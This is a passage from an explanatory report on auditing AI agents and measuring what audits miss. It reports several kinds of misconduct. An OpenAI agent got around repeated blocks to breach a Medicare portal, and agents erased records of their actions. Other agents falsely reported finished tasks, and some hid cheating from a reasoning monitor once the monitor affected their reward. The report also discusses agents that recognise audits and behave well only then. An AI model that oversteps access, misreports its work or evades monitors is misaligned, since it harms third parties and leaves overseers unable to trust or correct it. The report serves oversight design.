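### Unclear, late and mistaken verdicts

Withholding a reward can mean scoring the attempt as zero or leaving it out of training. If 40% of the attempts in a group pass and each is scored against the group average, a pass counts as +0.6, a failure as −0.4 and an omitted attempt as 0. An agent that has failed therefore gains 0.4 by making the evidence unclear. Scoring unclear attempts as zero removes that gain, but it also penalizes successful attempts that nobody recorded. A reasonable compromise is to omit an attempt when the agent couldn't have made the evidence clearer, such as when a website updates late, and to score it as zero when the agent could have secured a record but didn't.

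Delaying the reward is often better than guessing. Han and colleagues' storage method makes this practical, and their system could recover some of the discarded questions by checking them again a few days later. For the meals, waiting until noon on Monday does little harm. A wait of months is more of a problem, because the model will have changed since the attempt and the reward will be for behavior it may no longer show.

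Revoking a reward is much harder than reclaiming a payment, because later training builds on the change the reward made to the model. The developer can return to a saved copy of the model and repeat the training without the bad verdict, but only if somebody logged which verdicts went into which update. Revoking a verdict does help in the records that agents read. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied, so it is better to withhold the label until the evidence is available.

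Checking the process as well as the result can stop a trick from spreading, but only if the check catches it often enough. In the first round of the meals example, the average reward per attempt is 0.9 for the trick and 0.105 for honest work. A monitor that only cancels the reward has to catch 88% of the trick's passes before honest work gets the higher average reward. If a caught attempt scores −1 instead, catching 44% is enough.

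Agents can learn to evade a monitor when its findings count toward their reward. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. Once its findings affected the reward, agents under heavy training kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

The evaluator should therefore keep at least one check out of training. It could send someone to the shelter to check a random sample of the deliveries that passed, and never use the findings as rewards. If 20 visits turn up no fakes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the passes are fake. If 100 visits turn up none, the limit falls to 3%.

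## Auditing for effects nobody reported

A surprise visit to the shelter can expose a fake delivery, but it won't reveal that the caterer dropped another charity's order to make room for the agent's, because nobody at the shelter knows. The 200 meals arrived, so the agent's claim is true, and the evaluator has a correct answer to every question in the resolution rule.

An oracle is given a question to answer, but an auditor also has to work out which questions somebody should have asked. Bonds, challenge windows and juries don't help with that, because they test claims. The agent claimed nothing about the other charity, so a challenger has nothing to dispute, however large the bond is.

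An evaluator can narrow this gap by having the operator sign a list of everyone the agent dealt with and everything it changed, and state that the list is complete. Any omission would then be a false claim, which could lose the operator the bond. But somebody would still have to find the omission, and no single record can confirm that nothing else happened.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a website where the government agency Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026) that OpenAI's research team had been using an internal model to research health spending online. The agent got around the site's repeated blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to the server. Albanese said there was no evidence that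 it had reached anyone's personal information.

The dates below come from Albanese and from government documents summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the US) | The agent breaches the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
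| September 11 | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the government's cyber security center |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 24 | Albanese announces it |

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article on a site that tracks AI incidents, OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, which it did because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything before the email.

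OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the episode as part of "internal training and evaluation", where an evaluator normally controls everything that matters. An evaluator checking the agent's answer about health spending would have had no reason to look at the Medicare server, and might even have rewarded the breach if the files helped the agent answer correctly.

OpenAI's first search was also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered only on September 29 that its agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government site in June. It told the state government within days, which suggests that the four-week wait in the Medicare case was avoidable. The Australian government has also reviewed the Medicare incident, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI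 Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it published only the recommendations, not the findings.

### Reports that contradicted the system

The Medicare agent's operator had logs to search. An agent's own report can add little, as a smaller study shows. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, a chat service and broad control of their own virtual machines. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of its system showed otherwise. Some, for example, reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

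One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset the whole email account, and Natalie approved this twice. Ash then announced that the reset was complete, but it had disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

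A state check could have tested whether the secret was gone, since that was the purpose of the request. The damage to Chris's set-up is harder to catch because nobody had asked whether Ash could still use email afterwards, and Ash was reporting to Natalie, who had little reason to check.

Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often such failures happen, and their study can't support an estimate. The participants were looking for failures, and the agents ran with fewer restrictions than the software's security guidance recommends. A single case is enough to show that a weakness exists, but it takes many cases without a failure to show that failures are rare.

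### Where unreported effects leave traces

An agent that acts on the outside world usually leaves traces in systems that its operator doesn't control. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined the public records of a web security service. It found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and evidence of agent activity at least two months before the earliest previously reported incident. The records also showed attempts to hack three public data providers. The Medicare portal was not among the three, so even this search missed the breach that led to a national inquiry.

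Outside records can also be incomplete or hard to attribute. Asymmetric Security, a forensics company, traced agents to 55 websites within days of starting its investigation, according to Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026). The company also found evidence that the agents had erased some records of their actions. Transluce, the research lab behind the urlquery study, found hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site but would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026).

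The caterer's order book is the useful outside record for the meals. A cancellation a few minutes after the agent's order would be worth following up by phone.

**Asking the people the agent dealt with.** An evaluator normally asks an outside party to confirm a specific point, such as how many meals arrived. To find an unreported effect, it has to ask a more open question, such as "Which other orders did you change that week?" The caterer knows the answer but may not want to give it. Other people can't answer because they don't know that anything happened. If OpenAI had asked Services Australia in July whether its systems were in order, the agency would probably have said yes. The evaluator also can't ask people it doesn't know about, such as the other charity.

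**Complaints from outsiders.** A complaint channel lets affected people come forward, so the evaluator doesn't have to find them. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites anyone to report weaknesses they find in its systems. This suits a stranger who notices a flaw, but OpenAI used the same kind of channel to report that its own agent had already exploited one, and the email waited for the next daily check.

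People harmed by an agent need a way to reach its operator. The other charity knows that its dinner didn't come, but it will blame the caterer unless somebody mentions the agent. The operator could include a contact address with every order and ask the caterer to pass it on to anyone affected. This would be easy, but it would bring in some mistaken complaints and still miss small harms spread over many people, none of whom loses enough to complain.

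**Disclosure by the operator.** The operator usually has the most complete logs, but searching them can be expensive. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations, according to *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

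Operators can disclose only what they have found, and an operator that searches harder will have more to admit. At an Australian parliamentary hearing where OpenAI apologized, Anthropic said a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic's agents may well have behaved better than OpenAI's, but a less thorough search would have produced the same statement, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without access to the records.

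Australia's review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time. The government accepted this, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that there is no reporting rule or start date yet. A deadline that runs from the first credible sign of a breach would have shortened OpenAI's four-week wait, but not the eight weeks before it, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach. It would take a duty to search for breaches to shorten that earlier period.

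### Reconstructing a finished job

An in-depth audit is an attempt to establish everything an agent did in one completed job. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed this work in a computational biology lab. Researchers there give agents such as Claude Code and Codex ordinary lab tasks, then examine the outputs and logs.

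Some runs appeared to have completed the task, but closer review showed that they depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. In others, the researchers' wording of the task changed what they were testing. Passi and Singh explain the difficulty by distinguishing a scientific method, which is an agreed procedure that other people can check, from an agent's "working", which is improvised. The agent's assumptions and substitutions may not be visible in the result, so an auditor has to connect the final output to the steps that produced it and know the field well enough to recognize an unacceptable step.

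They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when the work is usually right. Their recommendations include guaranteed access to incident records, independent review, and enough time and authority for the people doing the checking.

This work is qualitative and doesn't measure how many failures an audit misses. The lab was also a favorable setting, because the team had designed the tasks, kept the logs and knew what good work looked like. Someone auditing a catering order would have less to go on, and the audit would come after the other charity had missed its dinner.

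### How much a clean sample establishes

Because in-depth audits are slow, an evaluator can usually afford only a sample. Suppose a fraction p of all jobs involve a hidden failure, and an audit always finds it. The chance that n randomly chosen audits all come back clean is

(1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of jobs have a hidden failure, the chance that n audits all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. With 300 clean audits the bound is 1%, because a higher failure rate would produce 300 clean audits less than 5% of the time. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

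If an audit catches only a fraction c of failures, the bound becomes 3/(c × n).

| Clean random audits | Audit catches every failure | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Doubling an audit's chance of catching a failure therefore improves the bound as much as doubling the number of audits. An evaluator can estimate that chance, c, by planting failures and counting how many the auditors find, but it can plant only the kinds of failure it has thought of.

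The value of c also depends on the kind of failure. If the auditors ask only whether the food arrived, c is zero for canceled orders at other charities, and no number of clean audits provides evidence about those cancellations.

Sampling is also a poor way to find rare but serious effects. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million involved a break-in, a billion runs would contain about 1,000 break-ins, but 300 random audits would have a 0.03% chance of finding one. A developer worried about such events has to search all of its logs for warning signs and save in-depth audits for the runs that show them.

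### Samples the agent or operator can predict

The 3/n rule assumes that every job is equally likely to be audited. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders, 100 of them for weekends, when the auditors don't work. Twenty weekend orders go wrong and no others do. If the auditors check 300 weekday orders, they find no failures and report an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, which is really 2%. A random sample of 300 from all 1,000 orders would have had less than a 0.1% chance of missing all 20 failures.

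An agent that can tell which jobs are audited causes a similar error. If it recognizes 90% of the audits in advance and behaves well in those, only a tenth of the audits test its usual behavior, and 300 clean audits give an upper bound of 10%. If it recognizes all of them, the audits give no bound. The evaluator rarely knows what share the agent recognizes, so it can't simply correct the bound.

Drawing the sample after the jobs are finished is safer, because the agent can no longer change what it did. This works only if someone has kept records of every job. The evaluator should also draw from a list that the operator didn't write, since an operator could leave a bad job off its own list. For catering orders, the card company's list of charges would work, though it would omit anything the agent did without paying, as when the OpenAI agent read files on the Medicare server.
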